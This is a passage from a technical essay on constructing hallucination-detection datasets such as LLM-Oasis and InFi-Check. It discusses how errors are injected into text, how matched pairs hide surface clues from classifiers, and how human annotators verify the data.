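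The instruction for writing the falsified passage is also ambiguous. GPT-4 is supposed to work from the paraphrase and all the extracted claims, "including the falsified one". Taken literally, those claims include both the true claim and its false replacement. A passage that included both would place 60% of the forest in Brazil and most of it in Peru, and even a reader who knew nothing about the Amazon could see the contradiction.

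The printed examples avoid this contradiction, and the formula for U replaces the true claim. However, the paper's December 2024 version gives a different instruction. It asks for a text based on the "original unaltered + altered" claims and as similar as possible to the output of step 2, which is the pair of claims, not the paraphrase. Both versions report the same counts and average lengths, so the dataset apparently did not change, but it is unclear which instruction produced it. A builder should tell the model to leave out the true claim, then use an NLI model to reject any falsified passage that still entails it.

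Changing one claim can also change the claims around it. In the factual passage, Einstein formulated the theory of relativity, "a cornerstone of modern physics". The falsified passage replaces relativity with quantum mechanics, so the quoted phrase now describes quantum mechanics. That description happens to be true too. If GPT-4 had chosen plate tectonics instead, the description would have been false as well, giving the passage two false claims.

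This does happen in a second version of the Amazon example, in the paper's appendix. Its source passage says that most of the forest is in Brazil and that Brazil has 60% of it, and GPT-4 listed these as separate claims. It falsified only the first, but the final passage reads "with Peru housing 60% of the rainforest", which contradicts both. The passage is still correctly labelled False, but a researcher who trained on the list of claims would have a record of only one false claim where the passage contradicts two.

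The instruction to falsify the most relevant claim makes this more likely, because other claims in a passage tend to depend on the central one. A builder who wants exactly one false claim could falsify one that no other claim refers to, though the error would be less important.

Cutting pages into windows can make even a factual passage wrong. The checkers' guidelines show a window that opens with "This type of meringue is safe to use without cooking" and introduces Swiss meringue two sentences later. "This type" refers to something before the window, probably another kind of meringue. The extracted claims still describe Swiss meringue as safe to use without cooking, and the guidelines mark them as correct. Starting each window at a paragraph break would prevent many such errors.

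### What a matched pair controls for

If the true passages came from an encyclopedia and the false ones from hoax websites, a classifier could separate them by subject or style without checking any facts. In a matched pair, the same subject appears once labelled True and once labelled False, so recognising the subject does not help. The same applies to every name, phrase and stylistic feature that the two passages share.

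Simple counting shows how far this protection goes. The probability that a passage is False, given that it contains a word w, is:

**p(False | w) = falsified passages containing w / all passages containing w**

If the edits never add or remove a word w, it appears equally often in factual and falsified passages, so the probability that a passage containing w is falsified is exactly 50%. Suppose instead that "primarily" appears in 1,000 factual passages and their 1,000 falsified partners, and that GPT-4 also adds it to 500 other falsified passages. The probability rises to 1,500 / 2,500, or 60%. Pairing therefore makes the edited words a weaker clue to which passages are falsified, but does not remove the clue.

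Pairs also allow stricter scoring. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes giving credit only when a model correctly labels every example in a near-identical group. An evaluator that overlooks the edited claim gives both passages the same label, so it scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 0% on this measure. An evaluator that labels 70% of passages correctly in a set of complete pairs could get both labels right in anywhere from 40% to 70% of the pairs. Scirè and colleagues report only balanced accuracy, so their scores don't show how often an evaluator can tell the two passages of a pair apart.

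### Clues that can remain

The falsified passages in LLM-Oasis average 3.6 tokens more than the factual ones. The falsified claims are only 0.4 tokens longer than the average extracted claim, so claim length can't explain most of the gap. When writing the passages, GPT-4 seems to spell out the false claim more fully than the true one. In the Amazon example, a seven-word phrase about Brazil becomes a ten-word clause about Peru.

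An example about skin protection in the December 2024 version shows a larger change. GPT-4 falsified the claim that plants are biological agents that affect the skin by calling them chemical agents. The factual passage includes "flora and fauna" in a list of living things that can cause reactions. The falsified passage drops that phrase and adds a sentence about "chemical agents like plants". It is six words longer and no longer mentions animals, even though GPT-4 had not falsified the claim about animals. Any passages that kept both the true and the false claim would also add to the gap in length.

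How well length predicts the label depends on how widely passage lengths vary, and Scirè and colleagues report only averages. If the lengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, labeling every passage above 84.7 tokens False would be right about 54% of the time. That makes length a weak clue, but not a negligible one, since the models they prompted without evidence reached at most about 62% on the gold set.

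Other datasets have much larger length gaps. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words, while half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. Rejecting every answer of 55 words or more would therefore give a balanced accuracy of at least 62%.

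Word choice can reveal even more about a sentence's label. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write sentences for an NLI dataset, using the instructions given to crowd workers for an earlier one. For each image caption, a model wrote one sentence that the caption entailed, one that it contradicted and one that it left undetermined. GPT-4 often wrote contradictions about people "swimming in a pool". That phrase appears more than 10,000 times in the training set built from its sentences, and a sentence containing "swimming" was a contradiction 92% of the time. Ten well-chosen words were enough to classify over 60% of each model's sentences correctly, compared with about 33% by guessing.

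GPT-4 also chose the falsehoods in LLM-Oasis and may have overused some there too. The effect should be much smaller, because Wikipedia is more varied than image captions and each false claim sits inside about 80 tokens of shared text. The size of the effect would still have to be measured.

### Checking for clues with a text-only classifier

To measure such clues, a builder can train a classifier on the passages and their labels without giving it any evidence. If the classifier does better than chance on new passages, something in the text reveals the label. Scirè and colleagues do not report this check. They tested language models without evidence, but they had not trained those models on the pairs, so the models could not have learned patterns specific to the dataset.

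Fact-checking researchers have used this test for years. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers shown only FEVER's claims performed nearly as well as the best systems that also read the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeats the test on FEVER with a newer model. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which introduces a related dataset that adds evidence from tables, describes checking for links between words and verdicts during annotation.

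The closest published parallel to LLM-Oasis is the medical dataset in *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Kwok and colleagues started from MedHallu, which pairs correct answers written by people with false answers written by a language model. In one pair, an online AI-text detector rated the false answer 72% likely to be AI-written and the correct answer 3%. To remove this difference, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers and then introduce one small error into each rewrite.

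| Dataset | What the classifier saw | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Claim only | 61.5% | 33% |
| FEVEROUS | Claim only | 58% | 56% |
| NLI sentences by crowd workers | Sentence without its caption | 72% | 33% |
| NLI sentences by language models | Sentence without its caption | 86–96% | 33% |
| MedHallu | Surface features of the answers | 80–88% | 50% |
| MedFabric | Surface features of the answers | 31–56% | 50% |

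Proebsting and Poliak's NLI figures suggest that language models leave stronger clues than people do when they write freely. The medical results show that rewriting both texts and keeping their wording similar can remove most of the signal. Having the same model write both texts was probably not enough. In an early version of MedFabric, GPT-4o had already rewritten the correct answers, but the average overlap within a pair was only 0.23 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The average rose to 0.87 once Kwok and colleagues set a minimum of 0.7, which 85% of the released pairs meet. LLM-Oasis has no such filter and relies on the prompt to keep the two passages similar.

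A classifier with no useful clues should score near chance, so 31% is oddly low. This can happen when one text of a pair is in the training data and its near-identical partner is in the test data. The classifier gives the partner the label it learned for the first text, which is always wrong. Scirè and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping everything from one source passage on the same side of their training-validation split. A builder should do the same when running the text-only check, or this effect could hide a real clue.

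The classifier should also see one passage at a time, as the evaluator will. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, measured the word overlap between hallucinated and correct answers and reached an AUC-ROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular test. Their baseline uses both answers, so it shows that the two kinds differ in wording, but not that a reader could tell them apart from one answer alone. In LLM-Oasis, a program that saw both passages and chose the longer one might do well, even though length is a poor clue to whether a single passage is factual.

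### Interpreting and acting on the result

Large pretrained classifiers complicate the check because one may label the Einstein passage False using what it learned in pretraining about who developed relativity. It therefore helps to start with simple programs that contain no facts about the world, such as one that uses only passage length and one that counts words. If these score above 50%, the dataset contains a surface clue to the label.

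If only the pretrained model does, the builder can delete the sentence with the changed claim from both passages and train again. In a perfectly matched pair the remaining texts are identical, so any score reliably above 50% means that GPT-4 changed something else. The full dataset is large enough to detect small effects, since a fifth of it is about 32,500 passages, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 points on the 2,000 gold examples.

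There is no agreed pass mark. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test for programs that verify citations, treats a lead of 5 points over the baseline as evidence of an exploitable clue. A classifier that used only title length, number of authors and year led by 4.6 points. For LLM-Oasis, where evaluators without evidence beat guessing by 12 points at best, a 5-point clue could account for a large part of the result. Reporting how far an evaluator exceeds the text-only score is more informative. Hussain and Kantarcioglu similarly flag any detector whose AUC-ROC is within 0.05 of their text baseline.

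A classifier's low score rules out only the clues it could have used. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a study of altered financial texts, compares language models with a simple classifier that uses length, punctuation, numbers and word overlap. The classifier did much worse, and the study concludes that surface clues don't explain the models' success. The comparison is convincing for those four features but doesn't cover words that a model uses often, such as GPT-4's "swimming pool".

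A high score does not prove that a trained evaluator relies on the clue. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found weak surface clues (AUC-ROC 0.56) in a large synthetic training set. A model trained on that data depended on them no more than one trained on a paraphrased version without them. However, both models answered only 28–30% of four-option questions correctly (guessing gives 25%). They had learned so little that the experiment could hardly have detected a shortcut.

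A more direct test is to swap the surface features that usually mark true and false answers and see whether the evaluator's score drops. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) built 131 pairs of answers this way. Rewriting for style can alter the content, though. In 40 of the 111 pairs made after a pilot round, a model acting as judge flagged the false answer as possibly no longer making the same statement. The researchers themselves checked all 40 pairs against sources and kept them.

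Another option is to test the evaluator on errors written by a different model. *HalluPeer* (2026) did this, and the scores barely changed. But Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers, trained on one language model's sentences, also did well on sentences from the other models. Models can share writing habits, so a stable score does not rule out that the evaluator relies on a clue common to both models' writing.

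Once the builder has found the clues, a program can easily remove some of them by discarding pairs whose wording changed outside the edited sentence or whose lengths differ by more than a few tokens. A harder clue to remove is that only the falsified passage has been edited. The builder could have the model also replace the chosen claim in the factual passage with a different true claim from the same Wikipedia page. Both passages would then contain an inserted claim, but only one of these claims would be false.

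## Choosing which errors to inject

GPT-4 chose the falsehoods in LLM-Oasis fairly freely, so each pair shows that a claim is false without recording what kind of error it contains. Other builders fix the kinds of error in advance, which affects how hard the errors are to find and how much a trained evaluator can say about them. The methods are easiest to compare on a single true sentence:

> Marie Curie had already isolated radium when she won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

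### Rule-based edits

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built training data for FactCC, a classifier that checks one sentence of a summary against a news article. To make each false example, a program took a random sentence from an article and replaced a name with another name from the article, a number with another number, or a pronoun with a similar pronoun, or it added or removed "not" after an auxiliary verb. In the Curie sentence, "had already isolated" would become "had not already isolated", and 1911 might become 1903. The true examples were the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back.

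Rules make it easy to generate data, and these produced just over a million examples. But the program doesn't account for what words mean. It puts people, places and institutions in one group of names, so it could write that Warsaw had isolated radium. An example in the paper has a football coach called Bordeaux. An evaluator can reject such a sentence without checking the article. Other errors are hard to express as rules. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, and it couldn't handle errors that depend on several summary sentences, because it processed them one at a time.

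Still, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences generated by summarisation models, while the same model trained on FEVER reached 52%. Kryściński and colleagues had first studied the summarisers' mistakes, which were mostly wrong names, numbers and pronouns, and chose rules that would inject similar errors. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes the difficulty of simulating every kind of error as the main limit on this approach.

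One of the methods in *CLIFF* (2021) hides part of a sentence and has a language model fill the gap. For example, a rare owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" becomes one found dead in London. If "radium" is hidden in a sentence saying that Marie Curie isolated radium, a model might write "polonium". This is a much better falsehood than "Warsaw" because Curie discovered polonium but never isolated it. The model could also fill the gap with something true, so the "false" label needs checking.

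### Errors written by people

Crowd workers wrote the errors in *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022). Each worker received a news article and its published summary, and made the smallest edit that put one error into the summary. This produced 889 matched pairs. Workers had to introduce a specified type of error in 693 of them and could introduce any error in the other 196.

The seven types combine two distinctions. An error can be in the predicate (what happened), an entity (who or what), a circumstance (when or where) or a coreference (a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing). Errors of the first three kinds are also either intrinsic, using information from the article, or extrinsic, using information from outside it. If the article mentions Curie's 1903 prize in physics, then "the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" is an intrinsic entity error, and "the 1911 Nobel Prize in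 Medicine" is probably an extrinsic one.

Ma and colleagues tested twelve automatic metrics by checking how often each scored the correct summary above its altered version. On the pairs with assigned error types, all twelve did worse on intrinsic errors, where the false words also appear in the article. The results for one of the metrics, FactCC, reflect its training. Its AUC-ROC was 63% for intrinsic entity errors and 62% for intrinsic circumstance errors, which resemble the swaps of names and numbers from the article in its training data. It was 50–51%, no better than guessing, for predicate errors, which its training rules produced only by negation.

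Workers who could choose the error type generally wrote errors that were harder to detect. In a story about a burglary, a worker with an assigned type changed a "communal" elevator shaft to a communal staircase, and nine metrics ranked that pair correctly. A worker with no assigned type changed "communal" to "private", and only four metrics ranked that pair correctly. A similar edit to the Curie sentence would be "Marie Curie was close to isolating radium when she won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry". But free choice gives an uneven mix of error types. Of the 196 errors, 90 concerned entities and only one was a coreference error.

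Ma and colleagues also report that human-written errors differ from the errors that models make. A summarisation model assigned lower probability to the edited summaries than to its own output. The metrics' AUC-ROC was mostly 50–70% on BUMP, compared with 70–84% on a set of model-written summaries of similar news stories. Human authorship may not be the only cause of this gap, because the two summaries in each BUMP pair have nearly identical wording, while the model-written summaries vary in style and content.

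The model errors in that comparison were also natural, so the finding doesn't show that a model asked to write errors will write them differently than a person would. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 pairs of answers at set levels of corruption, with one answer in each pair produced by a language model and the other by an expert. Two evaluators who didn't know which was which rated 85% of the pairs as ties.

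### False continuations and typed insertions

In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write errors for FACTOR, which tests whether other models assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. Each item contains the opening of a document, its true next sentence and three false alternatives. The model under test passes an item if it assigns the true sentence the highest probability, after adjusting for length.

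InstructGPT, the error writer, first listed the words it would change and then wrote the new sentence, which kept its edits small. An NLI model discarded alternatives that didn't contradict the original, and a small language model discarded clumsy ones. The prompts covered five error types, and the selection step favoured variety, but the result was still uneven:

| Error type | The Curie sentence after such an edit | Share of FACTOR's Wikipedia errors |
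|---|---|---|
| Entity | Marie Curie had already isolated radium when she won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics. | 42.8% |
| Predicate | Marie Curie had already isolated radium when she declined the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | 25.4% |
| Circumstance | Marie Curie had already isolated radium when she won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | 24.2% |
| Coreference | Marie Curie had already isolated radium when he won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | 4.4% |
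| Link between events | Marie Curie isolated radium only after she won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | 3.2% |

Coreference and link errors are rare because many sentences have no suitable pronoun, time relation or cause to alter.

Human checkers found that 97.6% of the Wikipedia alternatives were false, but only 87.4% were self-consistent. Muhlgay and colleagues give the example of a couple who married in 2010 and divorced in 2009, which a reader can reject without knowing who they are. Another problem is that the NLI filter removes falsehoods the NLI model fails to recognise, which may be the ones an NLI-based evaluator most needs to train on. Anyone turning these items into passages would also need to add text after the false sentence, or every error would come at the end.

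In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) trained FAVA, a model that marks and corrects errors, on passages with errors inserted throughout. They had ChatGPT rewrite Wikipedia text as blog posts, tweets and other genres. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time, keeping the earlier ones and tagging each change. FAVA learned to turn the erroneous passage into the tagged, corrected version.

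Three of its six types involve contradictions: a wrong entity, a wrong relation, or a whole sentence that contradicts the evidence, such as "Marie Curie never worked with radium". The other three go beyond what FACTOR covers:

- An invented error refers to something that doesn't exist, as in "Marie Curie had already isolated radium with her lunar furnace".
- A subjective error is an opinion, such as calling her the greatest chemist in history.
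- An unverifiable error is a detail that no available source can settle, for example that she hummed on her way to the ceremony.

The subjective and unverifiable types don't necessarily make a passage false, so anyone reusing this method to build a True-or-False evaluator should leave both out or label them separately.

On real output from two chatbots, FAVA's F1 was 55% and 57% for entity errors, but 17% and 52% for claims about invented things. Showing that something doesn't exist can require a long search, and FAVA uses only five retrieved documents. When it only had to detect whether a sentence contained any error, its F1 was about 80% for both chatbots, so detecting an error was considerably easier than identifying its type.

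### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

*MiniCheck* leaves the statement alone and changes the document. In one of its two methods, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written statement into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. The Curie sentence contains the fact that she won the 1911 chemistry prize, and a suitable pair would be:

1. The University of Paris's first woman professor won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
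2. Marie Curie became the university's first woman professor in 1906.

GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the pairs. To make an unsupported example, it writes another document that leaves out one sentence. Without the second sentence above, for instance, a reader can't tell who won the prize. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining information doesn't support the fact some other way.

Each document can be used to test several statements. A statement with n facts yields 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of one or more facts, so two facts give three. If the missing sentence was about the prize, the document still supports the claim about radium, but not the claim about the prize or the full statement. One document therefore supports a statement that another doesn't, so an evaluator can't infer the label from the statement's wording alone.

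The other method uses real documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, then labels which of the summary's facts the section still supports as a program removes each of the section's sentences in turn. Together the two methods produced only about 14,000 examples, but these train a checker to combine evidence, which FactCC's word swaps rarely require. Neither method produces false passages (the Curie sentence stays true throughout), so the examples can train the checking step of a pipeline but can't serve as factual and falsified passages for the whole evaluator.

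### InFi-Check

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, published in January, pair each typed error with the evidence against it, an explanation and a correction. They start with BBC news articles and Wikipedia pages of 300 to 1,000 words and build the data in five steps:

1. A language model writes a summary of 100 to 200 words.
2. Another model finds the document sentences that support each summary sentence. Three models vote on whether the support is sufficient, and a model rewrites any sentence that fails until it passes.
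3. A model receives an error type and a method for producing it. It analyses the summary, plans the change and explains why the result will be false.
4. It writes the altered summary.
5. The pipeline assembles a record for every sentence, with the evidence, a supported-or-not label, the error type and an explanation that includes any correction.

The six error types are FACTOR's five plus extrinsic errors, which add details missing from the document. Bai and colleagues produce these errors in nine ways. Most are swaps, reversals or additions, but three produce less obvious errors. For example, one turns a forecast into a fact, so a company that predicted growth is said to have grown. Another shortens a phrase until it is wrong, so a work written in France and Italy is said to have been written in France.

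The third merges two sentences and gives one subject the actions of both. If the sentence after the Curie example said that her colleague André Debierne had discovered actinium, the merged sentence might begin "Marie Curie, who discovered actinium, had already isolated radium". This is a small version of the Dick Hanley error, in which a biography combined facts about two men.

Each summary appears in nine altered versions and one unaltered version. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the errors. The training set has 15,660 examples, and the test set has 519 from different documents.

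Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates checked 100 training examples and found no problem in 78. The most common problem, found in 11 examples, was that supposedly correct text in the summary contained an error the pipeline had missed. Another six examples had incomplete evidence. The injected error was faulty in only five: three "false" sentences were in fact correct, one had the wrong type and one had the wrong explanation.

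For the test set, GPT-4.1 discarded any example that seemed faulty. Three annotators checked 140 of the 519 examples and found two faults, both in summaries labelled correct. Bai and colleagues call the set manually verified, but they describe no manual check of the other 379 examples.

They then trained two small models on the data, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. An answer counts as correct only if it gives the right error type, and the average gives each of the seven labels equal weight:

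| Correct label | Test examples | Llama-3.1-8B before training | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | 85 | 32.9% | 84.7% | 95.3% |
| Entity error | 21 | 4.8% | 61.9% | 90.5% |
| Circumstance error | 29 | 13.8% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Coreference error | 64 | 26.6% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| Link error | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Extrinsic error | 38 | 0.0% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
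| No error | 252 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Average | | 23.8% | 64.7% | 90.9% |

The trained Qwen model averaged 92.3%. GPT-4o, which saw one worked example, had the highest average of the untrained models, above GPT-5 and o3. Much of the 26-point gap between GPT-4o and the trained Llama model comes from mislabeling errors rather than missing them. When answers were scored only as "error" or "no error", GPT-4o scored 90.0% and the trained Llama model 93.7%. Of the 30 link errors, GPT-4o marked 18 as correct and gave the other 12 the wrong type. The prompt printed in the paper lists the six types without defining them, so the untrained models had to guess how the types differ.

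Changing the model that wrote the errors made a larger difference. On a second test set with errors written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the trained Llama model's average fell to 80.7%, and its accuracy on entity errors fell from 90.5% to 38.1%. Each set has only 21 entity errors, but a drop from 19 correct to 8 is hard to attribute to chance. Naming error types was even harder on FRANK, a collection of errors made by real summarisers, where the two trained models averaged 35.5% and 38.7%. FRANK's summaries often contain several errors and the models tend to name only one, so these scores understate their ability.

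Bai and colleagues trained another Qwen model on the same examples with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". It scored 82.7% on the InFi-Check test, against 92.3% for the full version. On six other benchmarks it averaged 69.9%, below both the full version (83.7%) and the untrained model (73.6%). They credit the full version's higher scores to the error types together with the evidence and explanations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the types.

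The other ablation kept the error types but removed parts of the output. The Llama model's average fell from 90.9% to 75.0% without explanations and corrections, to 69.9% without evidence, and to 61.2% without going through the summary sentence by sentence. With all of these removed, the average was 20.6%, so the model evidently learned very little from the type labels alone.

### One error or several, subtle or plain

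Injecting a single error into a passage, as LLM-Oasis does, makes the passage harder to judge but the result easier to interpret. If an evaluator labels a passage factual when its only error is a reversed order of events, the builder knows which error went undetected. When a passage contains several errors, a correct verdict doesn't show which of them the evaluator detected.

Putting several errors in each passage suits a model that marks and corrects text, because each passage then provides more training examples. Mishra and colleagues put an average of 3.1 errors into each Wikipedia passage, or about 100,000 across the training set. They spent about $3,000, or 3 cents per error, close to the cost of a pair in LLM-Oasis. Bai and colleagues assume one main error per sentence and suggest correcting it, then checking the sentence again.

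Subtle errors make a test harder, but they are also more likely to be mislabelled. "Marie Curie was close to isolating radium" is clearly false, while shortening "isolated radium metal" to "isolated radium" is harmless. The trained InFi-Check models sometimes flag an acceptable shortening as an error. Obvious errors are easier to label correctly, but they may teach an evaluator to catch only obvious errors. Including errors of several grades of subtlety, as Gharsallah and colleagues do, shows how subtle an error has to be before the evaluator misses it.

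### Typed or free, general or domain text

Assigning error types to writers ensures that rare errors appear often enough to measure. BUMP has 98 coreference errors among the pairs with an assigned type and one among the pairs where writers chose the error freely. But writers don't always produce the type they were assigned. Ma and colleagues had to relabel 16% of the typed edits, often because a worker had treated a quantity as a circumstance. Each edit therefore needs a check that it has the right type, as well as a check that it is false.

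A balanced mix can also misrepresent how an evaluator will perform in use. FAVA's training data has about 15% of each type, while 48% of the errors that annotators found in real chatbot answers concerned entities. If r is the share of a type's errors that an evaluator catches and p is how common that type is in real text, then:

**Expected share of errors caught = sum of p × r over all types**

Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of entity errors and 40% of link errors. It would catch 65% of errors on a test with equal numbers of each, but 80% of real errors if four in five were entity errors and the rest were link errors. A builder who records the error types can calculate both figures. If the writer chooses errors freely and their types aren't recorded, the builder can calculate only the overall figure, which depends on the mix the writer produced.

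Simple rules can be useful again for some subject matter, such as statistical tables. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) built 78,503 claims from tables published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A program selected notable figures, such as a country's change in rank, and a language model put them into words. To falsify a claim, they multiplied a value by a factor such as 0.5 or 1.5, changed a rank or a count of years, or reversed a direction. These edits work because the program has the true figure and a record of what it measures, which FactCC's program lacked.

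Evaluators are also less able to check statistics from memory. When Devasier and colleagues hid the figures in their claims, the model that had written the claims filled in only 2% of them correctly. An evaluator may know about Curie's prize from training, but it has to find the right table to check a statistic. It can then diagnose the error exactly by reporting the wrong value beside the right one. But training on altered figures does little to prepare an evaluator for false causes, merged people or misleading pronouns, so one that will read ordinary prose needs those errors in its training data too.

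## Human checking and the gold test set

LLM-Oasis labels a passage False if GPT-4 was told to put an error in it, even if GPT-4 failed to do so. Scirè and colleagues therefore had five linguists check a sample of the data. Their checks show how often the pipeline fails, and the examples that passed became the gold set.

### What the linguists checked

The five linguists checked a reported 1,750 instances from each of the pipeline's four steps. For each step, every linguist judged 450 instances, 350 alone and 100 that all five judged. That makes 1,850 different instances, so the reported total may leave out the 100 shared ones. Only about one instance in 18 had more than one reader.

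| Step | What the linguists had to decide | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraction | Does the source passage state this claim, and is it a single fact? | 96.8% | 0.81 |
| Falsification | Does the altered claim introduce untrue information compared with the original? | 98.6% | 0.84 |
| Factual passage | Does the passage keep the meaning of each claim but change the wording? | 90.4% | 0.73 |
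| Falsified passage | Does the passage report every claim correctly, including the false one? | 89.2% | 0.72 |

Accuracy here is the share of GPT-4's output that the linguists accepted. The paper doesn't specify whether the 96.8% is a share of single claims or of whole lists. If it is a share of claims, and errors occur independently, a passage with the average 8.4 claims has only a 76% chance of a fully correct list.

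The falsification failure rate matters most for anyone training on the silver data, because a failed falsification leaves a true passage labeled False. At a rate of 1.45%, the full dataset would contain about 1,200 such passages.

### How to read the kappas

Fleiss' kappa measures how much several annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

**κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)**

P_o is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the items. P_e is the share that would agree if everyone chose verdicts at random at the group's overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

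Suppose five linguists judge 100 claims. All five accept 95 of them and reject 3, and they split three to two in favour of the remaining 2. The five linguists form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree on a unanimous claim, but only four agree on a split one, so P_o is (98 × 1 + 2 × 0.4) / 100, or 0.988. Of the 500 verdicts, 96.2% are acceptances, so P_e is 0.962² + 0.038², or 0.927. Kappa is then (0.988 − 0.927) / (1 − 0.927), or 0.84.

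If two of the unanimous rejections had also been three-to-two splits in favour, the share of agreeing pairs would fall only from 98.8% to 97.6%, but kappa would drop to 0.53. When nearly every item is correct, kappa depends on a few disputed ones. At a failure rate of 1.45%, the 100 shared falsifications would contain only one or two failures, so the reported kappa of 0.84 is a rough estimate.

The guidelines also required the linguists to settle difficult cases in joint sessions. The paper doesn't say whether the kappas measure agreement before or after these discussions, which would have raised it.

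### The errors they found

Some extraction errors came from conditional sentences. One source passage says that if interest rates were the main motive for international investment, foreign direct investment would cover many industries in fewer countries. GPT-4 extracted the claim "Interest rates motivate international investment", which states as fact a hypothesis that the passage argues against.

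Failed falsifications often changed a single word without changing the meaning. GPT-4 replaced "authored" with "wrote" in "Michael Ausiello authored the exclusive piece", and "milder" with "warmer" in a claim that Washington, D.C. has milder winter weather than New York. The ban on changing names, dates and numbers may make such errors more likely, since it leaves GPT-4 with mostly verbs and adjectives to alter.

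The linguists found that some generated passages left out details from the claims. In one case, the claim was that President Yeltsin formed the Russian Armed Forces in May 1992, but the factual passage gave only the year. Scirè and colleagues report that none of these omissions changed whether a passage was true. Many of the roughly 10% of passages that failed may therefore still have the correct label, though the paper doesn't break the failures down by type.

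### Disagreements that changed the guidelines

Several disputes were about how much a paraphrase may leave out. In one claim, Paul Revere designed a flat lid with a ridge for holding coals, and GPT-4's version includes the flat lid but not the ridge. One linguist rejected this version, and another accepted it because it kept the main meaning. It fails under the updated guidelines because the ridge is part of the design.

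In another case, the linguists debated whether "Holloway possibly disappears into blackness" and "Holloway possibly finds escape into blackness" describe the same event. They decided that both phrases do, and the guidelines now allow small differences in verbs if the event and the degree of certainty stay the same. The guidelines also require annotators to discard passages that mix languages and passages that are long unstructured lists, such as album titles with dates.

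Under the rules, a claim can count as lost even when the paraphrase preserves its meaning. In one worked example, the claim that someone retrieved an article on 11 January 2018 is marked as lost, even though the paraphrase says that the article appeared on January 10 and was "accessed the following day", which is the same date.

Other worked examples contradict the instructions. Annotators were told to put a "v" beside an altered claim that introduces something untrue, but the falsification example has an "x" beside every altered claim, including a plain negation. The "x" there probably means "this claim is false". The high accuracies suggest that the linguists followed the written instructions, but anyone reusing the guidelines should correct the examples.

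### What the linguists did not check

The linguists did not check whether GPT-4's list included every claim in the source passage. Scirè and colleagues say they skipped this check because a missing claim doesn't affect the test of individual claims, and because looking for missing claims would have taken more time and money.

A related gap matters more for whole passages. The linguists looked for each claim in the generated passage, but the guidelines did not ask them to look for statements that came from no claim. If GPT-4 had added an invented detail to a factual passage, all the listed claims would still have been there, and the passage could have entered the gold set labelled True. This is a real risk because missed errors in supposedly correct text were the most common problem annotators found in InFi-Check's training data.

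The falsification check also compared the altered claim with the original, not with outside evidence. One example in the guidelines changes the claim that the Plateau "served as a model for colonial capitals" to "for other districts". Both versions could be true, so a linguist could see that the meaning had changed without knowing whether the new claim was false. FEVER's annotators, by contrast, checked altered claims against Wikipedia, so they could discover that one was true. A builder could add the same step by having a second person look up each falsified claim.

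The linguists also took the Wikipedia passage as correct. Their labels therefore record agreement with a reference text, which the dataset then treats as truth. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how far apart those two standards can be. One annotator labelled 900 answers that three small language models had given to short factual questions, consulting outside sources when the reference answer did not settle a point. By these labels, 499 answers were correct. The researchers then compared automatic labels with the human ones:

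| Automatic labeller | Correct answers wrongly flagged | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model that requires the reference to entail the answer | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to judge faithfulness to the reference | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to judge factual correctness | 58 | 66 |

Most of the answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness standard added something true that the short reference didn't mention. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two was 0.81 by Cohen's kappa. Still, Valjakka and colleagues used only one person's labels for the main comparison, and they did not record how often annotators looked beyond the reference.

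LLM-Oasis largely avoids this problem because GPT-4 wrote its factual passages from the reference text. A builder who adds real model answers to a gold set will encounter it, since those answers often include true details that any single source lacks.

### From checked examples to a gold set

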